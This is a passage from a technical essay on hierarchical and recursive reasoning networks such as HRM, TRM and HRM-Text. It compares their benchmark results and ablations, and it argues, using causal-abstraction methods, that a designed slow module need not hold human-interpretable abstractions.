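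HRM probably does not get near a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that only four module runs come before the two that carry gradients. In the HRM paper's own plot of step-to-step changes, the slow state keeps changing even with $N = 7$ and $T = 7$. Jolicoeur-Martineau's smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), sends gradients through the whole last cycle and needs no fixed point. TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark, compared with 56.5% when trained with the one-step gradient.

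Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested the fixed-point assumption by giving the trained HRM very easy Sudokus with only one row or one cell left blank. At a fixed point, the network would keep a correct answer once it found one. On these puzzles it remained stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed in every segment when only one cell was blank. When Ren and Liu added partly solved copies of the training puzzles to the training data, these failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. An auditor who decodes a correct answer from the original network's slow state partway through a run can't assume that the answer will still be there at the end.

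### Learned halting

Most puzzles do not need all 16 segments. After each segment, a small extra head computes two values between 0 and 1 from the slow state, one for halting and one for continuing. The training target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values after the next segment. If the head gives 0.3 for halting and 0.7 for continuing, the network runs another segment. To train the network on long runs too, the training program sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments.

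Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that halting reduced training on Sudoku-Extreme to an average of fewer than two segments per puzzle. It also required an extra forward pass at every training step, because the target for continuing depends on the next segment. In the final tests, the network ran all 16 segments. Extra segments helped mostly on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues found that they added little on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose solutions usually need only a few transformations.

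### Results on puzzles

HRM has 27 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch for each benchmark on about 1,000 examples. On the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. In Maze-Hard, the network must find a shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and the path is always more than 110 steps long. Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

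| Model | Sudoku-Extreme, % | Maze-Hard, % | ARC-AGI-1, % | ARC-AGI-2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of HRM's size, single pass | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM, 2025 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM, 2025 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Augmented HRM, 2026 | 96.9 | – | – | – |
| Probabilistic TRM, 2026 | 98.75 | 87.0 | – | 9.7 |

The HRM paper's abstract describes its Sudoku and maze results as "nearly perfect". The Sudoku result came from a network trained on 3.8 million puzzles, whereas the one trained on 1,000 solved 55.0%. The figure of 1,000 examples also excludes the many variants that the training program makes by permuting digits or rotating and recolouring grids. For ARC-AGI, HRM learns a separate vector for each puzzle, solves 1,000 variants of the test grid and submits the two most common answers. HRM is specialised for the puzzles it is tested on, and its training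 data includes the worked examples in the evaluation tasks.

HRM still scored remarkably well for its size. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. It is less certain that the two-level split produced HRM's results, because TRM does better with a single network, which has at most 7 million parameters on three benchmarks and 5 million on Sudoku.

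Later gains on Sudoku came largely from giving the network more attempts. Ren and Liu combined easier training puzzles with altered inputs and several saved versions of the model to reach 96.9%. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, ran TRM 100 times on each Sudoku with random noise in its state, then used the halting head to select the most promising answer. This raised their TRM's accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% without retraining. On ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts, the method scored 9.7%, the same as their rerun of the plain TRM. Scores can also depend on when training stops. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that TRM's accuracy on unseen Sudokus declines late in training, while a simplified version's accuracy holds steady.

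General language models have since moved far ahead on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% at the end of 2025, and LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in June 2026. Small recurrent networks did better on logic puzzles. On 49 pencil puzzles of five types, the probabilistic TRM solved 91.2%, while the best of seven language models from early 2026 solved 34.7% when answering directly. Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that they had trained their network on these types of puzzle.

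### HRM-Text

Lakkapragada adapted HRM from a puzzle network that fills in a fixed grid to a language model with 83 million parameters. The model has an HRM core between two stacks of six ordinary transformer layers, with a learned halting head. It varied its number of reasoning steps between inputs but did not beat ordinary transformers of similar size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, it scored 26.2%, compared with 29.7% for GPT-2 Small.

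Sapient's own language model was more successful. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch in May 2026. It has a fast module and a slow module, each with 16 layers. For every prediction, the fast module runs three times and then the slow module runs once, and the model runs this cycle twice (LLLHLLLH, where L is the fast module and H the slow one). The model has no learned halting, so every token passes through $8 \times 16 = 128$ layers.

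The two models also receive their input differently. HRM feeds the puzzle into the fast module at every step. In HRM-Text, the slow state, which Wang and colleagues associate with strategy, starts as the token embeddings themselves, and the fast module receives the text only through that state.

#### Normalisation

Repeating a module many times makes it harder to keep activations and gradients at a workable size. Gradients pass easily through the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, but the stream is a running sum that keeps growing, and a loop adds to it on every pass. The original HRM rescaled this sum after every attention step and feed-forward network. This keeps the activations steady, but gradients can shrink as they pass back through many rescalings.

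HRM-Text uses the ordinary layout inside each module and rescales the sum once, when it leaves the module:

$$z_n = \mathrm{Norm}\left(z_{n-1} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{Sublayer}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\cdot))\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of module runs and $L$ is the number of sublayers. The outer rescaling returns the state to a standard size after each of the eight runs, but gradients pass through it only in the runs that carry them. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement MagicNorm. The argument for it depends on far fewer runs carrying gradients than taking part in the forward pass. In the final setting, five of the eight runs carry gradients, so the gap is modest.

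#### Longer gradient paths

HRM-Text starts training with gradients through the last two module runs, as in HRM, and gradually extends them to the last five (HLLLH, where H is the slow module and L the fast one). This trains the slow module on how its updates affect later fast ones, which the one-step gradient leaves out. The design also no longer depends on the state having reached a fixed point. When gradients went through all eight runs, rare but very large spikes disrupted training.

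#### Instructions and responses

Most language models first learn to predict every token of a huge body of raw text. HRM-Text trains only on pairs of an instruction $x_q$ and a response $x_a$, and its loss covers only the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(x_a \mid x_q).$$

The model never has to predict the instruction, so instruction tokens can attend to each other in both directions. Response tokens still attend only to the tokens before them.

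These changes account for much of the model's performance. HRM-Text scored 43.7% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, when its loss covered all tokens and each token attended only to earlier ones. Limiting the loss to responses raised the score to 50.6%, and adding two-way attention over the instruction raised it further to 60.7%. The same two changes raised the score of an ordinary transformer with equal training compute from 40.6% to 53.2%.

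The final model was trained on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, between Llama 3.2 3B (58.0%) and Olmo 3 7B (65.8%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for Olmo, which used about 250 times as much training compute.

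Some of this advantage comes from the choice of data and tests. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mimir* that multiple-choice tasks dominate HRM-Text's training data and that many of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice. When they repeated the tests, HRM-Text scored about the same as in its own paper, but some of its competitors scored much higher than that paper had reported. Qwen 3.5 2B, for example, scored 73.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.0% in the HRM-Text paper. HRM-Text also scored 0.0% on HumanEval's programming problems.

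### Mimir

In August 2026, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark and their partners presented Mimir, a larger model of the same design. It has 1.78 billion parameters, about 400 million of them in its embeddings, and uses the same LLLHLLLH schedule. They wanted a model for English and Danish trained only on data they had permission to use. They replaced unsuitable parts of HRM-Text's data with synthetic examples and added code, tool use and more tasks with free-form answers. They trained the first version repeatedly on a collection of 70.5 billion tokens, then continued training on an expanded collection of 103 billion to produce version 1.5.

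In version 1.5, the team extended the gradients to all eight module runs, which had been unstable in HRM-Text. Lowering each module's learning rate made this work. A change to a module's weights affects the output through every run of that module, so the team divided the learning rate by six for the fast module, which runs six times, and by two for the slow module, which runs twice.

| Model | MMLU, % | English, average of 7 tests | Mathematics and code, average of 3 tests |
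|---|---|---|---|
| Mimir v1.5 (1.78B) | 67.4 | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| Mimir v1 (1.78B) | 57.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| HRM-Text 1B | 58.7 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 62.8 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.5 | 70.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 79.5 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

Mimir v1.5 narrowly beats Qwen 3.5 9B, a model five times larger, on the English average. Its lead depends on tests of summarising, reading comprehension and resolving pronouns. It trails Qwen by 12 points on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge more, and by even more in mathematics and code. On ten Danish tests it averages 63.0 against Qwen's 53.1, but Danish was a main focus of its training and not of Qwen's.

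These results are enough to support the first premise, at least for small models with a limited range of tasks. Neither team has published a two-timescale language model close in size to the leading ones, and Schneider-Kamp and colleagues have not yet tried reinforcement learning on theirs. Mimir's small parameter count saves memory but not time, since it generates text about as fast as an ordinary model with as many layers as Mimir runs through, counting each repeat.

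## Whether the fast and slow split produces the performance

HRM combines repeated segments and deep supervision with two modules that update at different rates. Only the two modules form a hierarchy. If a single-state network with the same repetition and training performed equally well, designers would have less reason to build two levels, and an auditor who attributed HRM's success to its slow planning module would probably be wrong.

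### HRM with one module instead of two

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported such a test in August 2025. The team kept HRM's training data, repeated segments and voting, but replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that also had about 27 million parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. With a single segment, the two scored the same. With more segments, HRM scored higher than the transformer, but its lead shrank as the number of segments grew further. HRM also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

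The number of segments mattered far more than the two-level recursion. Going from one segment to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with many segments. When ARC Prize allowed only one segment in the test, a network trained with up to 16 still scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single segment. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of the analysis, repeated segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-level recursion raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%.

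In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and its state. They doubled the fast module from four layers to eight to keep the total number of layers the same, and updated its single state at every step. This version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

Ge and colleagues suggest a different explanation for HRM's ability, one that doesn't require a slow planner. The one-step gradient trains the network to go straight from any intermediate state it reaches to the final answer. Consistency models, which are related to diffusion models but faster, learn in much the same way to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a few steps. A well-trained HRM can likewise solve some Sudokus in two to four segments.

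Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM's released Sudoku network with four others of similar size on 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. One was a recurrent transformer that updates a single state 16 times, and another was a Universal Transformer, an older design that applies the same layer repeatedly. At their best checkpoints (versions saved during training), these two flat networks solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles. A transformer that ran only once never solved more than 0.4%. The recurrent transformer slightly outperformed HRM, so this level of performance required repetition but not a second level.

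The flat networks' scores varied widely between checkpoints, however. The checkpoints neighbouring the recurrent transformer's best one solved only 34.4% and 32.6% of the puzzles, and two of the Universal Transformer's checkpoints solved less than 10%. Rodrigues and Kang chose the best checkpoint using the same 500 puzzles on which they report its score, which slightly inflates these networks' scores. With so few puzzles, a difference of two or three points could also be due to chance. The comparison therefore shows that a flat network can match HRM on Sudoku, but gives little reason to think it is better.

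### The Tiny Recursive Model: two states, one network

Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM has a single two-layer network, $f$, which updates two states. The output head reads the answer from $y$, and $z$ serves as working memory. With the puzzle $x$, one cycle is

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{six times, then} \quad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{once}.$$

TRM uses the same weights to update $z$ and $y$, and the presence or absence of $x$ in the input is enough to distinguish the two updates. Each cycle updates $z$ six times and $y$ once, so a segment of three cycles runs the network 21 times, for a total of 42 layers. TRM therefore still has a fast state, $z$, and a slow state, $y$, and removes only the separate modules for them.

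| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme, % |
|---|---|
| Two states, one two-layer network | 87.4 |
| A separate network for each state | 82.4 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| Attention instead of a fixed mixing of positions | 74.7 |
| One state | 71.9 |

The last row is the best evidence from puzzles in favour of two states. The one-state version runs the same network equally often, but its accuracy is 15.5 points lower. Adding more than two states also lowers accuracy, so the result gives little support for hierarchy in general. Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler explanation is that a network with one state has to store its current answer in the same place as its working memory.

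Using attention lowers TRM's accuracy on Sudoku nearly as much as removing a state does. Even with one state, TRM solves 71.9%, far more than the original HRM, which solves 55.0% with two states and two modules. Extra depth doesn't close that gap. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave HRM more updates per segment, its accuracy peaked at 62.3%, with 84 layers per segment.

### One state with many update rates

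In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, from November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda found a way to make a single state work. Their model, STRM, has the same number of parameters as TRM and runs its network equally often. Its state $s$ has 512 channels at each position, meaning 512 numbers, and the model updates all of them after every run:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\odot s + a \odot f\big(\mathrm{Norm}(s) + x\big).$$

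The symbol $\odot$ means that each channel has its own rate $a_d$, which stays fixed at test time. A channel with a rate of 1 copies the network's latest output. A channel with a lower rate keeps a running average of its outputs, in which recent ones count most. The rates fall smoothly from 1 in the first channel to 1/49 in the last:

$$a_d = \left(\tfrac{1}{49}\right)^{(d-1)/511}.$$

Suppose the network's output for a channel jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. After seven runs, a channel with a rate of 1 contains 1, one with a rate of 1/7 contains 0.66, and one with a rate of 1/49 contains 0.13. The network reads all the channels on every run, but the output head and the halting head read only the slower half, where the rates are below 1/7, so a result in the fast channels can affect the answer only by influencing later runs.

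STRM solved 91.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles at the end of training, averaged over two runs. Glass and colleagues retrained TRM with a slightly improved recipe, and it reached 88.3% at its best checkpoint but fell to 77.3% by the end. On six types of pencil puzzle, STRM scored 84.7% and TRM 76.3% at their best checkpoints, and both scored about 94% on Maze-Hard. On ARC-AGI-1, STRM scored 50.0%, compared with TRM's published 44.6%.

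The maze result shows that data preparation can matter more than architecture. TRM's original training program rotated and mirrored each maze together with its solution. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the transformed path was often not the one the benchmark counts as correct. After Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, TRM scored 94.5%, compared with its published 85.3%. That gain is far larger than the difference between TRM and STRM at their best checkpoints.

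They then removed parts of STRM and trained it again on Sudoku.

| Version of STRM | Training puzzles, % | Test puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Heads read all channels | 97.1 | 86.9 |
| One shared rate of 1/7 | 96.1 | 81.9 |
| No averaging (all rates 1) | 99.3 | 55.0 |

Without averaging, the network solves almost all its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones, so it has largely memorised the training set. Averaging at a single rate recovers 27 of the 36 percentage points lost. The other nine come from the range of rates and the slow readout together, which this comparison can't separate because a network with one rate has no slower channels to read. The readout's own contribution is uncertain because the two runs without it ended about seven points apart, at 83.4% and 90.5%.

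Glass and colleagues conclude that the slow state in TRM acts mainly as a form of regularisation, which discourages memorising. An answer produced in a single run barely changes a slow average, so the network has to produce it consistently over many runs for it to have much effect. On this account, slowness helps because HRM and TRM learn from only 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. The benefit may be smaller for language models, which usually learn from much more varied data.

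STRM removes the separate modules, the second state and the nested loops, but keeps part of the hierarchy. Its designers still separate channels by update rate and take the answer from the slow ones, so the slow half counts as a designed level. The boundary between the halves is no longer a natural one, though, because it lies between channels 256 and 257, whose rates differ by less than 1%. An auditor would know where to read the answer, but would have no reason to expect plans on one side of the boundary and details on the other.

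*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) also points to stability. It found that the largest and most consistent gains came from how the repeated computation was optimised and stabilised. Doubling the layers from four to eight or widening the network gave no consistent improvement, and extra segments helped mainly on arithmetic and Sudoku. According to Glass and colleagues, the paper compared HRM, TRM and a plain looped transformer in one training setup and found the hierarchy unnecessary, although the improved model still has two states. The looped transformer's designers reported 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt, but their model has twice as many layers as TRM and trained for twice as long.

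*Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a design with even less prescribed structure, which reuses layers at random during training. The network may learn the computations that other designs build into a fixed schedule.

### Two speeds on text

On text, the most striking result in favour of two speeds comes from Han, who turned HRM into a language model, HRM-LM. Its fast module has one transformer layer and runs 12 times, and its slow module has another layer and runs after every third fast step. Han compared HRM-LM with a flat alternative, a Universal Transformer that ran one layer 12 times, and with an ordinary transformer, training all three on web pages for 10,000 steps.

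| Model | Parameters | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| HRM-LM | 1.23 billion | 4.18 |
| Flat loop, narrow | 0.47 billion | 6.40 |
| Flat loop, wider | 0.82 billion | 7.62 |
| Flat loop, widest | 1.22 billion | 7.58 |
| Ordinary transformer, four layers | 1.28 billion | 4.56 |

A model with a loss of 4.18 nats typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 1 in 65. At 7.6 nats, the probability is about 1 in 2,000, which suggests that the larger flat models had learned little beyond which tokens are common. Adjusting the learning rate, the warm-up or the starting weights barely changed where the loss levelled off, and gradients remained stable for most of the run. Han therefore attributes the failure to flat iteration itself.

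Several of Han's other results make this doubtful. The narrow flat model did better than the wide ones, which is odd if flat iteration sets the limit. The widest model began training with a loss of 139 nats, although guessing evenly among all the tokens would give 10.8. One of the wider models started normally and still stalled, so bad starting weights can't be the whole explanation. A flat loop of 48 steps got down to 5.74 nats before its loss rose again. Han considers that run too unstable for a fair comparison, but it shows that a flat loop can get below 7.6 nats.

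The training setup may also have been poorly suited to large flat models. After 10,000 steps, an ordinary transformer with 12 layers and 3.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.40 nats, worse than the 4.51 nats of a two-layer transformer.

The most direct test of the two speeds varied how often the slow module ran. The loss was 4.08 when it ran after every fast step, so that both modules had the same speed, and 4.20 when it ran after every third. The equal-speed version had only four fast steps, so its gradients covered a larger share of the computation, and Han offers this as a partial explanation for the lower loss. Even so, a model without two speeds avoided the plateau and did better than the standard version.

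HRM-LM had other advantages over the flat loop that could explain this. It has separate weights for its two modules and an extra layer for the input. Learned gates control how much of each state it keeps, and its output combines both states with the encoded input. Han also froze the slow state of the trained model, which raised its loss from 4.3 to 8.3 nats. This shows that the trained model depends on its slow module, but a model trained without one might have learned to compensate.

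The comparison with an ordinary transformer is much closer. With standard settings and three runs each, the four-layer transformer had a lower loss than HRM-LM, 4.70 against 4.90. After Han tried eight combinations of learning rate and warm-up for each model, HRM-LM had the lower loss, 4.31 against 4.54, but Han ran each combination only once. HRM-LM also took about 4.5 times as long to process a text.

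#### HRM-Text's matched comparisons

The HRM-Text paper has better evidence because its flat loops trained successfully. Wang and colleagues gave all the models about the same training compute and tested them on DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. RINS is another design that repeats layers.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | DROP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
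| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 82.2 |
| RINS | 1 billion | 60 billion | 79.9 |
| Ordinary transformer, deep | 3 billion | 60 billion | 77.0 |
| Looped transformer | 1 billion | 60 billion | 76.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 1 billion | 170 billion | 75.3 |
| Ordinary transformer, wide | 3 billion | 60 billion | 74.0 |

HRM-Text led the looped transformer by six points and RINS by just over two. HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, compared with 56.7% for the best of the other models. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter transformer.

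Flat looping may work here and fail in Han's experiment because the loops contain different numbers of layers. Han's flat model repeats a single layer, so every step applies the same transformation. HRM-Text's modules have 16 layers each, so a looped transformer of the same size and width would have 32 different layers in its loop. Those layers could perform different functions within each pass, even with only one speed.

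Training differs as well. Han sent gradients through only the last two of 12 steps and rescaled the running sum inside every layer, which Wang and colleagues say can make gradients vanish in deep networks. Han's batch sizes also imply well under a billion tokens in 10,000 training steps, compared with 60 billion for the looped transformer. In a longer run, the narrow flat model began to escape its own plateau only after 7,000 steps, so the larger ones might have needed more time. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

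Wang and colleagues also compared HRM-Text with a TRM-style language model, in which the fast and slow modules share their weights. At 0.6 billion parameters and with the same update schedule, the two models scored about equally on most tests. On GSM8K, for instance, HRM scored 78.4% and TRM scored 78.5%. But TRM needed twice the compute, because sharing makes each module as large as HRM's two together. A 1-billion-parameter HRM, which used about as much compute as that TRM, reached 84.5% on GSM8K. Separate weights therefore seem useful on text, although they made TRM worse on Sudoku.

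Wang and colleagues propose that HRM-Text does better than the flat loops because it makes better use of its depth. They applied a logit lens at each layer and measured how far the decoded prediction was from the final one. In the ordinary and looped transformers, the prediction settled in relatively early layers, while in HRM-Text it kept changing until late layers. This fits the original reason for using two speeds, which was to stop repeated computation from settling too soon, but it doesn't establish that the difference in speed causes the better performance.

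The paper does not test a version of HRM-Text whose two modules keep separate weights but run equally often. Its closest comparison is a 1-billion-parameter TRM that alternates fast and slow updates. That model scored 67.6% on GSM8K, but it used four module runs instead of eight, and its training was unstable. Until someone trains the equal-speed version, the results support using HRM-Text's whole design on text, but they are only weak evidence that the two speeds improve performance.

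## Why a designed level need not be a level of abstraction

The second premise is that designed levels match abstractions people recognise, such as words, propositions or plans. Much of its appeal comes from the two meanings of "level", which engineers use for a part of a network and philosophers use for a way of describing something. A module that is high-level in the engineers' sense may represent only the spelling of words.

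### Six meanings of "level"

| Meaning | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Position in the network | How many layers lie between the input and the activations |
| Sequence resolution | How much text each vector stands for |
| Update rate | How often the activations change during a run |
| Unit of prediction | What the model outputs in one step, such as a byte, a token or a sentence |
| Abstraction of content | Which distinctions between inputs the activations keep and which they drop |
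| Legibility | Whether a person with the available tools can tell what the activations stand for |

The builders choose a level's position, resolution, update rate and unit of prediction, and anyone with the code can check these choices. Whether it is a level of abstraction depends on what the network learned, and how legible it is depends on both that and the reader.

A level often has some of these properties without the others. The last layer of BLT's decoder is the farthest from the input, but it is used to choose the next byte. BLT's global model works on patches, although BLT as a whole predicts bytes. HRM's slow state does not have a low resolution, since it keeps a vector for every cell of a Sudoku grid. In STRM, the single-state puzzle network, a slow channel's running average makes a guess about a cell steadier but no more abstract.

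Abstraction does not guarantee legibility. A checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file to detect copying errors, drops nearly every distinction between files, yet nobody can learn anything about a file's subject from it. The file's text is legible to anyone even though it drops nothing. Premise 2 therefore requires the network not only to abstract but also to keep the distinctions that people care about.

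### From a coarse module to an understandable one

The mistaken inference runs from the diagram to the auditor's understanding in four steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *The module is coarse.* The code settles this.
2. *So its content is abstract.* This needs evidence that the module drops distinctions. For example, two wordings of the same claim should produce nearly the same activations, and a probe should struggle to recover the wording.
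3. *So the abstraction is one that people use.* This needs a human-level variable, such as "the dog is ill", that corresponds to particular activations, and interventions on those activations that have the effects the variable predicts.
4. *So people can understand the module.* This needs evidence from people, who should predict the model's behaviour better after seeing what the module contains.

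A coarse vector need not be abstract, because it usually has room for the details that a summary would leave out. A patch of six bytes contains at most 48 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 16,384. An English sentence of 200 characters, the longest that the Large Concept Model accepts in one piece, takes up 1,600 bits. A network can't use all that room reliably, but the margin is large enough that shortening the sequence doesn't force it to discard the spelling.

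### When a network implements a human-level description

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio proposed four "nearly independent" levels for describing a system such as the brain: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. All four describe the same system. An engineer can describe a pocket calculator as adding numbers, carrying digits or switching transistors, but no single part of it is the "adding numbers" level.

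A diagram of a network does little to help describe it more abstractly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend using methods from cognitive science to study language models at each level.

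The theory of causal abstraction gives a more exact test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do two different shapes and two different faces. A natural algorithm for objects $A_1$ to $A_4$ is

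$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2],\qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4],\qquad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where the brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A network $\mathcal{L}$ implements an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set. The function $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In other words, an auditor who changes the network and then translates the result should get the same answer as one who translates the change and then runs the algorithm.

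Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". The auditor replaces the activations that supposedly stand for $B_1$ with those from another run, in which the first pair didn't match. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should change to "no". Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the algorithm is used to predict the result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual measure of fit, which is the share of such swaps that have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

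Geiger and colleagues also describe a tiny hand-built network for this task. Two units in its first hidden layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$. Together they stand for $B_1$, and the layer's other two units stand for $B_2$. The next layer has four units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Even in a network this simple, the parts of the human-level description do not match the layers.

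When researchers looked for the same algorithm in a trained network, they found no group of neurons that stood for $B_1$ or $B_2$. They found the variables only after rotating the layer's vector space, because each variable corresponded to one or more directions spread over many neurons.

According to *Causal Abstraction*, an earlier paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), aligning a network with an algorithm requires a partition, which assigns a group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables, and a map for each group, which translates its activations into the variable's values. A designed level provides a candidate for a group but no map, and an auditor would need the map to know that a certain pattern in the coarse stream means "the dog is ill".

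Finding a map is too easy if any map is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The models can't do this task, yet the results of the swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time. However, the more a model had been trained, the simpler the map it needed.

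Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm under a contorted map, but argue that this explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. They also hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A module's name does not show that any of these conditions is met.

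### Two networks with the same wiring

Builders could train two copies of a sentence-level model for different goals. Each copy has an encoder, a transformer that predicts the next sentence vector, and a decoder. They train the first copy, Meaning, to give a sentence and its translations nearly the same vector, and the second, Spelling, to store the exact letters of each sentence in its vector. The vector for "The dog is ill" would then be close to the one for "Le chien est malade" in Meaning, but close to the one for "The dog is tall" in Spelling.

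The two copies have the same diagram, number of parameters and number of coarse vectors. Decoding doesn't reliably distinguish them either, because an auditor who decodes the vector for "The dog is ill" may get those words from both.

Swapping vectors is a more informative test. The auditor replaces the English sentence's vector with that of the French one and checks what the model predicts next. In Meaning, the prediction should barely change. In Spelling, the two vectors are very different, so the prediction will stay the same only if later layers have learned to derive the meaning from the letters. They may well have, since a model has to derive the meaning somewhere to predict the next sentence well. The auditor would then have to look for the meaning inside the transformer, because the sentence vectors encode letters.

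The SONAR paper comes close to this experiment by comparing training losses. The version that copied sentences almost word for word was poor at matching translations, while the chosen mixture of losses copied less exactly but matched translations far better. These differences came from the training losses, which a diagram of the network does not show.

### Whether patches match words

The best evidence that a network can find words on its own comes from H-Net. Hwang and colleagues found that, in English text, the one-stage model puts most of its boundaries at spaces, much as SpaceByte's fixed rule does. In the two-stage model, the first stage also puts boundaries among the first few letters of words. The second stage produces chunks that are words, numberings such as "(ii)", and some short phrases, including "the backbone" and "such as". When the team deleted the spaces, the model often still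 separated the words. These findings come from worked examples, not counts of how often the boundaries are right.

A learned router can also cut through ordinary words. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows a passage in which a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net cut "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", put "ecking" in the same chunk as "the", and split "model" across three chunks. The paper's own method kept both words whole, though its designers presumably picked a passage that favours their method.

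*H-Net++* (2025) compares chunk boundaries in Persian text with the correct boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un" and "happy" in "unhappy". It uses F1, which combines the share of a model's boundaries that are correct with the share of correct boundaries that the model finds. The original H-Net scored 68.4% and the improved version scored 73.8%. ByT5-fa, a Persian byte model that doesn't learn chunks, scored 52.3%, so a model can get part of the score without learning chunks.

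#### Boundaries from entropy

BLT's entropy rule also has some basis in language. *ByteSpan* (2025) traces the idea to a 1990 study by Elman, who noticed that a network's prediction errors give clues to where words, morphemes and common phrases begin. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained small models on the speech sounds of 31 languages and used the models' uncertainty to divide the sounds into words. They also built a subword vocabulary from entropy. With it, a small language model scored 81.3% on a test of word knowledge, up from 71.2% with a standard vocabulary.

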